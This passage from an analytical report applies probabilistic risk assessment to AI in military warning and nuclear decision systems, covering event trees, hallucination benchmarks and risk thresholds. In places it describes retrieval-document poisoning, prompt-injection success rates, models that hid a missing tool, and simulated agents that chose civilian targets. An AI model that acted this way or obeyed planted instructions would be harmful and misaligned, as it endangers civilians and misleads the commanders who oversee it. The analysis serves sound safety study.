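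Training the second reviewer barely helps, because even someone who never erred when working alone would still copy half of the first reviewer's mistakes. Making the same reviewer independent of the first cuts the risk by more than 80 percent. The command could, for instance, hide the first reviewer's verdict and have the second start from different source data. Yang and Park offer slight support for varying the work. They found lower dependence when the two actions were different types of task or took place on different parts of the control display, but higher dependence when the actions called for different kinds of thinking, perhaps because they were stages of a single task.

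The additional automatic check reduces the risk most, but only if it is independent of the existing check. If both checks relied on the same sensors and the high-dependence formula applied, the result would be about 0.0028, no better than halving the hallucination rate. A command that buys a second AI system to check the first should therefore find out what data the two share before assessing how accurate each one is.

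### Adding up the initiating events

A hallucinated threat is only one way for a warning centre to go wrong. Each initiating event needs its own tree, and the total risk is the sum of the results. In symbols, if event i happens f<sub>i</sub> times a year and all the safeguards fail together with probability q<sub>i</sub>, the expected number of wrongful actions per year is

R = f<sub>1</sub>q<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>q<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>3</sub>q<sub>3</sub> + …

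Suppose the centre's vision software also mistakes a harmless object for a missile 50 times a year, and that once every ten years an out-of-date schedule of foreign rocket tests makes a routine test look like an attack. These figures are also illustrative. The second reviewer is highly dependent on the first throughout.

| Initiating event | Times per year | Cross-check misses | First reviewer misses | Second reviewer then misses | Wrongful actions per year |
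|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated threat | 10 | 1% | 10% | 55% | 0.006 |
| Misclassified object | 50 | 1% | 5% | 52.5% | 0.013 |
| Outdated test schedule | 0.1 | 50% | 90% | 95% | 0.043 |
| Total | | | | | 0.061 |

The rarest event contributes about 70 percent of the total, because the other systems and both reviewers depend on the same outdated schedule. In the Minab strike, repeated reviews likewise never corrected the official record. Eliminating the language model's hallucinations would lower this centre's total by only 9 percent.

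If wrongful actions occur at random at a steady rate R, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e<sup>−Rt</sup>. For this centre, that is about 46 percent over ten years. The steady rate is a simplification that suits a stable system better than one whose supplier replaces the model every few months.

A limit on the total also means that each event on the list can account for only part of it. In 1985 the NRC's advisory committee supported the principle that no single major issue should use up more than about 10 percent of a safety objective. If governments applied this principle to Saltini and Pan's example, the hallucinated threat could contribute no more than 1 in 100,000,000 per year.

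The sum includes only the events that the analyst thought to list. In the policy brief *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) shares the Arms Control Association's concern about AI in the conventional systems that inform nuclear decisions. An analyst who examined only the warning centre would miss a false report like the one about the Chinese ship.

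### From frequency to harm

So far the trees have counted wrongful actions without distinguishing them by how much harm they do. To estimate expected harm, an analyst splits the last branch by outcome and adds up the harm expected from each. Suppose that out of 1,000 wrongful actions, 900 raise the alert level until somebody notices the mistake, 99 lead to a conventional strike that kills 20 people, and one leads to a nuclear launch that kills a million. With 0.0055 wrongful actions a year, the conventional strikes cause an expected 0.01 deaths a year and the launches 5.5, so almost all the expected harm comes from the rarest outcome.

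This last step also changes the comparison with Saltini and Pan's limit, which applies to launches. If one wrongful action in 1,000 becomes a launch, the centre causes 0.0000055 launches a year, which is 55 times the limit. If every wrongful action counted as a launch, the figure would be 55,000 times the limit. The result therefore depends heavily on how often a leader would launch on a false warning, which has the least evidence of any number in the tree.

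Expected deaths may not be the only thing that matters. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed giving many early deaths in a rare accident slightly more weight than the same number of deaths spread over small accidents. Saltini and Pan avoid choosing weights by limiting the frequency of a single outcome, which is simpler but gives a commander no guidance on conventional strikes.

An event tree for false alarms does not cover the opposite error, in which the system or its reviewers dismiss a real attack. A complete assessment needs a second tree that starts from a real attack, so that the command can see whether a stricter check has merely replaced the risk of acting on a false alarm with the risk of dismissing a real attack.

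### Adapting the method to AI

Nuclear engineers can estimate a plant's risk from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and generators. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that this doesn't work for a modern AI model, because nobody can divide the model into parts with known failure rates, its behaviour can change with each new release, and it may fail in ways no earlier system did. The paper keeps the overall method but changes how assessors find hazards, trace them and express the results.

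To find hazards, an assessor examines four features of a system: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the access and surroundings that let it act, and the areas of life it can affect. The assessor imagines each in turn at its highest plausible level, holding the others fixed, and considers what harm becomes possible. In the Chinese ship case, this exercise might have drawn attention to the chatbot's access to secret signals intelligence.

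Assessors use event trees to trace hazards forward from a feature of the system to a harm, and fault trees to trace them backward from a harm to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Working backward can reveal initiating events that a forward search missed.

One of the paper's examples shows a limit of the calculations above. Someone plants a misleading document in the collection that an AI system consults, and the system retrieves it during ordinary work and then takes a harmful action. An event tree with fixed percentages assumes that errors occur at random. But an enemy will choose a document that the cross-check and the reviewers are likely to accept, so failure rates measured on accidental errors will be too low.

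Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to report likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. When data are scarce, bands reflect the uncertainty better than precise figures do, but the uncertainty grows as an analyst multiplies them. In the original example with independent reviewers, if the hallucination rate and the three miss rates could each be about three times higher or lower than stated, the result could be anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.1 wrongful actions a year.

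Whether such a wide range is useful depends on the question. If every wrongful action were a launch, even the bottom of the range would be 100 times the proposed limit, and the centre would clearly fail. If only one in 1,000 were a launch, the range would run from a tenth of the limit to 1,000 times it, and the assessment could not show whether the centre met the limit. Analysts would then need better estimates of the inputs, which may be hard to get for failures this rare.

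The framework favours breadth, on the view that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than a precise answer to the wrong one. This makes it better suited to finding neglected dangers than to proving that a system's risk stays below one in 10,000,000. It covers general-purpose AI and harm to society as a whole, so a military command would have to supply its own scenarios and failure rates.

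Saltini suggests three variables for the nuclear case: the attributes of the model, the scope of its role, and the degree of human control and redundancy. These fit the event tree fairly well, since the model's attributes determine how often it hallucinates, its role affects how many assessments it makes and what can follow from a false one, and human control and redundancy provide the branches. But she also holds that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. No calculation can show that this will never happen while AI has any influence on the decision, so her principle is closer to a ban on certain uses than to the limit she proposed with Pan.

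### What fault trees found about inadvertent nuclear war

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to calculate the risk of nuclear war from false warnings. Their fault tree, which does not include AI, models a war in which the United States or Russia wrongly believes that it is under attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. They call this inadvertent war and reserve "accidental" for launches that no leader ordered. Saltini and Pan use "accidental" more loosely, so a treaty that adopted their limit would have to state that it covers a launch ordered because of a false warning.

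The model follows the American warning procedure. When one sensor raises an alarm, operators hold a conference and investigate. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the attack, they hold a more serious conference to assess the threat. If they have high confidence in the warning, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch. In the model, it is assumed that an alarm from a single sensor might be enough during a crisis if nobody can explain it in time.

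Barrett and colleagues had some data for the early steps. Between 1977 and 1983, American operators held 43 to 255 of the first type of conference each year, and either none or two of the second. For the last step, they knew of only one case, in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket led a Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. When the feared event had never happened, they began by treating every probability between zero and one as equally likely, then adjusted for the cases in which it had not occurred. With only one past case, this method gives an average launch probability of one in three, which reflects the lack of evidence as much as anything about leaders.

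The median estimate was 0.009 inadvertent wars a year, or about one every 110 years, and the mean was 0.02. The 90 percent range ran from 0.0002 to 0.07, a factor of 350. When the researchers assumed that leaders would believe a false warning only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.003. The researchers advise readers to focus more on the ranges and trends than on any single value. Their false-alarm data were already 30 years old, and they suspect they overestimated the chance of a crisis between the two countries.

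The comparisons between possible reforms are probably more reliable than the totals. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, giving leaders more time to identify a false alarm, the median would drop from 0.009 to 0.003. If both kept their forces at a lower state of alert half the time, it would drop to 0.005. The comparisons depend on the same uncertain inputs as the totals, but an error that doubles the estimate before a reform will often roughly double the estimate after it.

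Reducing the number of false alarms lowered the estimated risk less than one might expect. In the model, each past alarm that people resolved is evidence that they will resolve the next one, so having fewer alarms raises the estimated chance of failure per alarm. The same would happen at a warning centre whose AI system filtered out most false alarms before a person saw them. Unless the centre ran drills, its reviewers would have less practice, and its commander would know less about how well they cope with the remaining alarms.

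History is only a loose check on such a model. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war would justify rejecting a best estimate above 0.08 a year. Their own estimates are well below that limit, but estimates a thousand times lower than theirs would also be consistent with the record.

Even the bottom of their main range is 2,000 times the limit that Saltini and Pan suggest. If the model is roughly right, the two countries would exceed a limit on total risk even without AI, so no restriction on AI alone could bring them below it. A limit on the risk that AI adds is more workable and fits the goal that AI should not make nuclear war more likely. But a state would then have to estimate the risk with and without AI, and a later report by the think tank RAND found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of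 inadvertent nuclear war.

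## Estimating hallucination rates and proving that failures are rare

Every event tree needs a figure for how often the AI system produces a false output. Companies and independent testers publish many such figures, but those for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, range from 2 to 51 percent. These rates are useful for comparing models on the same test, but they are a poor guide to how often a system will mislead a command staff. No feasible amount of testing can show that a failure is as rare as Saltini and Pan's limit on accidental launch would require.

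### How testers arrive at a rate

To measure hallucination, a tester chooses questions, sets a rule for what counts as a false answer, and decides how to treat refusals. Each choice can change the measured rate by a factor of several.

The choice of questions can move the measured hallucination rate from zero to more than half. Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on the researcher's own biography, and several leading models, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made no errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 950 opening questions about court cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and follow-up questions from a second language model. Claude Opus 4.5, from the same company as Sonnet 4.5, had an average hallucination rate of about 60 percent on this test without web access.

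Fan and colleagues make the model cite a source for each factual claim, except in the programming questions. An automatic grader then looks up the source, reads the full text if necessary, and checks that the source exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. Their definition leaves out faulty reasoning and outdated training data, which they regard as separate problems. A command would care about both, because the brigade in Louisiana received wrong travel times and the Minab target record was years old.

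The grader makes mistakes too. Fan and colleagues compared it with two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours on a little over 120 claims. The grader agreed with the students on 87.9 percent of judgments about whether a source supported a claim, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5 percent. That level of agreement is enough to distinguish a model that hallucinates 60 percent of the time from one that does so 30 percent, but not to measure rare errors. If one claim in 1,000 is false and the grader wrongly flags one sound claim in 100, it will flag about 11 claims per 1,000, about ten of them wrongly.

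Refusals cause the most confusion about hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software. It defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all the questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. It also gives a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79 percent of the questions correctly. It therefore gets about 12 percent wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9 percent. Its error rate is 12 percent of all questions, 13 percent of the questions it fully answered, or 57 percent by Artificial Analysis' definition.

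Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates on the same test, at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, comes next at 8 percent. A small model can score well because declining to guess lowers its rate. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero but would be useless to a staff.

Some refusals come from safety filters and are unrelated to a model's knowledge. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, passed about 8 percent of the tasks in one group of tests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in the score. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of results that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. It also found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.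 An analyst who asks about weapons components might also get an answer from a fallback model, and the main model's published hallucination rate would not apply to that answer.

Finally, Fan and colleagues measure hallucination rates mostly per claim, while other testers measure them per response. If 1 percent of claims are false and each summary contains 40 independent claims, about one summary in three contains at least one false claim. An event tree whose initiating event is "a false summary" would be badly wrong if somebody entered the rate per claim.

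### Rates for current models

Models have improved quickly on these tests. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. A year later the best score was 67, on a version from which the company had removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 percent, compared with 92 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered slightly more questions correctly.

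OpenAI's own figure for Astra is much lower, and it changed twice within about a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, then changed it to 2 percent, and then changed it back. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2 to 9.4 percent and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. A variation of a few points is about as large as Astra's 4.2 percent rate.

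Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of test items. Without that number, nobody can calculate the margin of error. If there were 500 items, a measured rate of 4.2 percent would be compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 6 percent, and with 5,000 items the range would narrow to between 3.6 and 4.8 percent.

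OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Because these conversations are especially likely to cause hallucinations, OpenAI expects much higher error rates on them than in ordinary use and warns against treating the results as production rates. If this is the test behind the 4.2 percent, Astra probably errs less often than that in ordinary chats. However, military questions could be harder than both ordinary chats and the test conversations.

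Access to sources greatly reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. In Fan and colleagues' test, web search cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60 to about 30 percent, and GPT-5.2 with search did about as well. Many of the remaining errors attach an invented detail to a real source, so a reviewer has to read the source to catch them, not just check that it exists. Models also hallucinated more in later turns of a conversation because they built on their own earlier mistakes. An analyst who works with a chatbot for an hour may therefore face a higher rate than single-question tests suggest.

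### Tests on military tasks

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested whether language models choose unlawful targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted as agents in 90 simulated multi-turn crises across three regions. Drinkall counted how often they chose to strike civilian objects and objects with both civilian and military uses. The simulation also assigned each action a value for the civilian casualties it would probably cause, to measure how much harm a model would tolerate.

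All three models struck civilian objects, at rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini averaged 0.90. The average casualty value of the models' choices rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a test of only one question would have missed much of the problem. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

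These results do not measure hallucination, because a model may describe a power station correctly and still recommend bombing it. In an event tree, bad advice based on true facts would be a separate initiating event, and checking each claim against its source would not catch it. Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. A commercial model acting as a country in a game has different instructions from a planning tool in a headquarters, where staff officers would review a proposed target.

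A command also needs to know whether a model gives the same advice twice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models to respond to a military crisis in their own words, then used an automatic measure to compare the meaning of repeated answers. All five models were inconsistent, and some pairs of answers recommended courses of action that had almost nothing in common. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could cause more inconsistency than the randomness in how a model generates text.

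A model can give inconsistent answers without being wrong, just as two good staff officers may propose different plans, but inconsistency makes testing harder. If trivial changes in wording can change a model's answer, one correct answer is weak evidence that it will answer the same question correctly next time. A tester has to ask each question many times in different words, and those repetitions add less information than the same number of new questions would.

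The models in both studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones behave better in some related tests. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally require a web search while the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose the missing tool in its final answer ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. That is encouraging for a headquarters, where a tool should report when it loses its connection to a database. Testing whether Astra would also choose fewer civilian targets would require rerunning simulations like Drinkall's.

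### Why the rates transfer poorly to war

AA-Omniscience mainly tests what a model remembers from training. Military staff more often ask a model to summarise dozens of reports, and how well it recalls facts may not predict how well it summarises. Much of the material is also secret, recent and full of local abbreviations. For nuclear command and control, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing systems on data relevant to their deployment, because public measurements of hallucination are not enough. It also recommends testing them with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

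Realistic military data also rarely comes with verified answers against which to check a model's output. Commands can partly avoid this problem by testing models on past operations whose facts historians or investigators have since established, provided the model did not learn the outcome in training.

A benchmark also measures how often a model fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. In war, an enemy can fake radio messages, disguise a decoy as a launcher, or hide instructions for the model in a document it will read (prompt injection). The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 hidden-instruction attacks. According to OpenAI, attackers who could try 15 times succeeded in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios, down from 27.0 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model is much safer, but the figure depends on how many attempts the enemy gets. An enemy will also reuse an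 attack that works, so failures that were rare in peacetime may come in clusters.

Updates can make a measured rate obsolete even if the enemy does nothing. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. A staff that trusted Mythos 5 because it often declined to answer would have to reassess that trust after the update, because the old test results describe a model the command no longer uses.

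Field experience could correct some of these problems, but only if people record it. To calculate a rate from cases like the Chinese ship, an analyst would need to know how many such cases there were, how many errors nobody had noticed, and how many AI-assisted reports the command had produced.

If two reviewers independently check the same batch of reports, their results can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so probably found about half of all errors, which suggests that the batch contains about 30. Together the reviewers found 25, leaving about five that both missed. The real number is higher if the reviewers tend to overlook the same errors, such as those caused by an outdated record that both believe is current.

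### How many faultless cases a proof needs

Suppose a command avoids all these problems. It tests one fixed version of a system on n independent cases that are representative of real use, and finds no failures. How low a failure rate can it claim?

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through one case without failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all n is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The usual standard is 95 percent confidence. It rules out any value of p so high that a faultless test would have less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The highest value that remains satisfies

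(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 300 faultless cases, the command can claim a failure rate below 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 faultless cases. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases. If engineers then fix the fault, the count strictly speaking starts again, because they have created a new version. Drinkall's 90 simulations average 30 per model. By the same rule, a model that never struck a civilian object in 30 simulations could still do so in up to 10 percent of further simulations.

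The same calculation applies to operating time. It would take about 30 million years of operation without an accidental launch to show directly that a warning system causes one less than once in 10 million years. A thousand identical systems running side by side would need 30,000 years.

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, proving this takes three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing cannot establish such rates. They also found that models that extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers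 remove faults still require an enormous amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued that someone who starts with no particular opinion about a system's failure rate, and sees it run for ten years without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running for another ten. To be confident about the next million years, that person would need to have been nearly confident before the test began. They found that combining test results with good engineering practice and analysis of the system's structure helps, but not enough to justify such confidence.

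An AI system can, however, run much faster than an aircraft can fly. To meet Saltini and Pan's limit through better software alone, the warning centre in the event tree would need an AI system that reports a false threat in at most one assessment in 10,000,000. Testing for that rate takes 30 million faultless assessments, and a large computing centre could run that many. It would be harder to prepare 30 million realistic cases with known answers and check the results. At one minute per case, the checking would take one person about 250 working years. An automatic grader could do it faster, but it would have to miss almost no false threats.

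The cases would also have to be independent. A computer can turn 300 scenarios into 30 million by changing dates, place names and wording, but if the model misunderstands something that none of the 300 contains, the new versions will not reveal it. In its system card, OpenAI makes a similar point about a test in which GPT-6 Astra never attacked two computer services that testers had planted as temptations. The company writes that this does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real settings, because two planted services during unusually hard problems provide limited evidence about other tasks.

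### Proving the parts separately

Defenders of event trees can answer that testers don't need to test the whole system directly. In the warning-centre example, moderate failure rates for the AI system, the cross-check and the two reviewers multiply to give one wrongful action in 10 million assessments. Testers could support each rate separately with 3,000, 300, 30 and 30 faultless trials, a total of 3,360 instead of 30 million.

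The saving is real if the safeguards are independent. Otherwise, the tree needs each safeguard's miss rate on errors that the earlier safeguards missed. The table shows how much routine work the centre would have to do before it encountered enough of these errors.

| Claim to support | Faultless trials needed | Routine assessments needed to supply them |
|---|---|---|
| AI system reports a false threat less than once in 1,000 assessments | 3,000 assessments | 3,000 |
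| Cross-check misses fewer than 1 in 100 | 300 false threats | 300,000 |
| First reviewer misses fewer than 1 in 10 | 30 false threats that passed the cross-check | 3,000,000 |
| Second reviewer misses fewer than 1 in 10 | 30 false threats that also passed the first reviewer | 30,000,000 |

The last row needs as many assessments as the direct test. At 10,000 a year, the centre would take 3,000 years to collect them. The tree therefore replaces most of the testing with an assumption of independence, and checking that assumption on natural errors takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to designs that relied on several separately written programs. The designers assumed that the programs would fail independently, and no experiment could confirm this for very low failure rates.

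Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had already found reasons to doubt that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict, because many of the programmers found the same parts of the problem hard. Two language models trained on much of the same text could share weaknesses for similar reasons.

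Planted errors partly solve this problem, because a drill that shows one reviewer the errors another has missed needs only a few hundred cases. But if trainers do not imagine the kind of false threat that would fool everybody, the drill will make the safeguards look more independent than they are.

Butler and Finelli's objection applies most strongly to nuclear launch. A brigade that wants fewer than one AI-assisted report in 1,000 to contain an invented fact can measure the rate directly, because it may produce thousands of reports a year and the errors are usually recoverable. The Federation of American Scientists describes American nuclear command and control as a system with over 200 components. If the total chance of an accidental launch were limited to 1 in 10,000,000 per year and that limit were split equally among the components, each could cause a launch no more than once in two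 billion years. Any calculation for limits this low has to rest mostly on assumptions.

### Expert estimates

For some inputs, expert opinion is the best available source. One is the chance that a leader would launch on a false warning, for which Barrett and colleagues had only one relevant case. Nuclear engineers face similar gaps, and the NRC relied on panels of experts for parts of its 1990 study of severe accidents at five American plants.

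Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) sets out a method for combining experts' estimates that tests how well they judge their own knowledge. Each expert gives a low, middle and high value for the unknown quantity, and does the same for test questions from their field whose answers the organiser already knows. Experts get more weight if their ranges contain the true answers about as often as they claim, without being too wide to be useful. For military AI, the test questions could ask how many planted errors a group of reviewers caught in the last drill.

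This can identify an intelligence officer who is habitually overconfident, but it cannot show that anyone is good at judging events that happen once in 10 million years. The 3/n rule applies to people as well, so checking even a claim of 1 in 1,000 would take thousands of comparable judgments.

Whether a system passes can also depend on how an analyst combines the experts' estimates. Suppose three experts estimate the yearly chance of a wrongful action at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 300, because the highest estimate dominates it. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1 in 10,000. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, the system would fail under the ordinary average and pass under the geometric mean. A regulator should therefore choose the method before seeing the estimates, and publish the individual estimates where secrecy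 allows.

### Ranges and comparisons

The warning centre's range, a factor of 100 in either direction, is the extreme case, in which the errors in all four inputs shift the estimate in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a factor of ten in either direction covers most of the possibilities. But they may not be independent, because an assessor who is too optimistic about the AI system may well be too optimistic about its reviewers.

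Neither range includes failures that the assessor did not think of. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer for these. A command could, for example, require the top of the range to be no more than a tenth of the command's limit. No data can establish that ten is the right factor, but people can challenge a stated buffer, unlike one hidden inside optimistic estimates.

Comparing two designs takes less information than showing that either meets an absolute limit, because an unknown that affects both equally, such as the chance that a leader would launch, cancels out of the ratio of their risks. The remaining differences are often large enough to measure. With 1,000 test cases for each design, a difference between error rates of 4 and 2 percent is unlikely to be due to chance, but those 2,000 cases could not show that either design met a limit of one in 10,000,000.

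A comparison can still mislead if the designs fail in different ways. On AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.2 has the best net score, while the two Gemini models have the lowest hallucination rates. Fable would suit a staff that checks every claim and wants as many correct answers as possible, while Gemini might be safer for a staff that tends to believe what it reads. A command would have to test each model with its own reviewers to find out which suits it. A comparison can also mislead when a software change alters how people behave, for instance when reviewers check less carefully because the new model makes fewer mistakes.

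The most useful comparison includes doing the task without AI. Human analysts also misread manifests and rely on old records, but commands seldom measure how often. Giving the same cases to a staff with the software and a staff without it would show which makes fewer serious errors in the same time. If the staff with AI does worse, the command has a reason not to use the system for that task, even though nobody knows the absolute risk of either. If the staff with AI does better, the command still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.

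## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Suppose a command compares its staff with and without AI. The unaided staff orders two strikes on false targets in every 1,000, and the staff with AI orders one. The result favours the software, but it doesn't establish whether one in 1,000 is low enough. To decide that, somebody has to set a risk threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. The paper was written for companies that develop AI, but an army faces most of the same choices.

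### What a limit has to specify

A figure such as "one in 10,000" needs a unit. Koessler and colleagues point out that American aviation regulators count catastrophic failures per flight hour, whereas British nuclear regulators measure the risk of death per year of a plant's operation. The British regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable, and they expect operators to keep reducing any risk in between.

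A risk limit per decision is easy to apply to a single target, but it lets total harm grow with the number of strikes. A yearly limit caps the total, but one wrongful strike in January could use up the whole allowance, and the commander would then have to stop using the system or ignore the limit. Whoever sets the limit must also specify whom it covers, because if ten headquarters are each allowed one wrongful strike a year, the force as a whole is allowed ten.

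A limit on average harm and a limit on the worst case can also lead to different decisions. One system might wrongly hit a house with two people in it 50 times a year, while another wrongly hits a shelter with 500 people in it once every five years. Each would kill an average of 100 people a year, so a limit on expected deaths would either allow both or rule out both. A strict limit on events that kill more than 100 people would rule out only the second.

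*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) connects this choice to the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the atomic bomb and later pioneered risk analysis. Engineers now use "societal risk" for the chance of an event that kills many people and "individual risk" for the yearly chance that a particular person dies. A family living beside a barracks may face far more risk than the city's average resident, and only a limit on individual risk would reveal that.

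Starr suggested that nuclear power should add at most about one death a year per 10,000 people, or 100 deaths a year in a city of a million. He compared this level with the ordinary risks of daily life. Residents might accept some risk from a power station that supplies their electricity, but civilians in an enemy city get nothing in return for the risk of a mistaken strike and have no vote on the limit. A military risk threshold therefore can't just be copied from a civil one.

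Whoever sets the limit must also decide whose deaths count. A longer check on a target may protect the people in the building but expose soldiers waiting for support, so a limit that counts only one group gives a staff reason to shift the risk to the other. Limits can also be stricter for some places. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, according to Koessler and colleagues. A command could likewise demand stronger evidence for any target near a school.

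### Better than the same staff without AI

A command can avoid choosing an absolute limit on risk by requiring that staff with AI cause no more harm than the same staff without it. This requirement is easier to test than an absolute limit, and it accounts for the mistakes staff already make without AI.

The Air Force has published one of the few direct comparisons of people and AI systems. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in an experiment called DASH 3, people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. AI systems took less than a minute, and the best reached 97 percent. The officer in charge said his team observed no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

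The comparison sets the best machines against typical people, and it measures whether a plan would work, not whom it might wrongly kill. A tactically valid plan can still rest on a false report. The results were also weaker in the earlier DASH 2 experiment, where the software was about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations there were valid only 70 percent of the time, though the Air Force says a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives a more cautious account than the official press release. Still, if about half of the options that people produce under time pressure are unusable, the human baseline is poor, and ignoring it when setting a rule would mean holding the software to a standard that real staff don't meet.

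A relative limit also has weaknesses. If both staffs rely on the same outdated database, both will strike the same school, and the software will pass. It will also pass if it halves the errors per strike while the force makes ten times as many strikes, even though there would be five times as many wrongful strikes. To avoid this second problem, the command would have to compare total harm for the same military result.

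Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold, arguing that AI fails differently from humans and less predictably. This is a good reason not to rely on a simple count of errors. If every headquarters runs the same model, one flaw can mislead all of them at once, whereas tired officers tend to make different mistakes at different times. But the comparison with humans is still relevant, because a commander who refuses the software still has to use the officers. A relative limit can settle whether AI improves on current practice, but a separate absolute limit is needed for disasters that would be intolerable even if people caused them just as often.

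### The cost of waiting

A ban or a delay also carries risk. Soldiers may die while a staff spends 19 minutes on a plan that software could have drafted in one, and an officer may bomb a house that he might have spared with better information. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the Israeli military's claim that the Gospel, an AI system that helps select targets there, reduced civilian casualties, but it also cites critics who call the system unproven at best.

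A hypothetical example shows how a command might weigh delay. An unaided staff wrongly kills ten people a year. New software would either cut this to six or raise it to 20, and nobody knows which. Fielding it at once lowers the expected number of deaths only if the command is more than about 71 percent confident that the software would reduce them. A three-month trial on past cases would lead to one additional expected death if the software turned out to be good, and would avoid ten extra deaths a year if it turned out to be bad. If the software could save hundreds of lives a month, a three-month delay would be much harder to justify.

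Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, took a position on this trade-off in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The strategy treats military AI as a race and turns this judgment into orders:

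- Suppliers should be able to deliver their latest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and this becomes a primary criterion for buying a model.
- The department must remove "blockers", among which Hegseth lists test and evaluation and certification.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that no statute imposes.
- Officials must measure how fast systems reach users, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions. Decisions about future funding will rest mainly on usage and mission impact.

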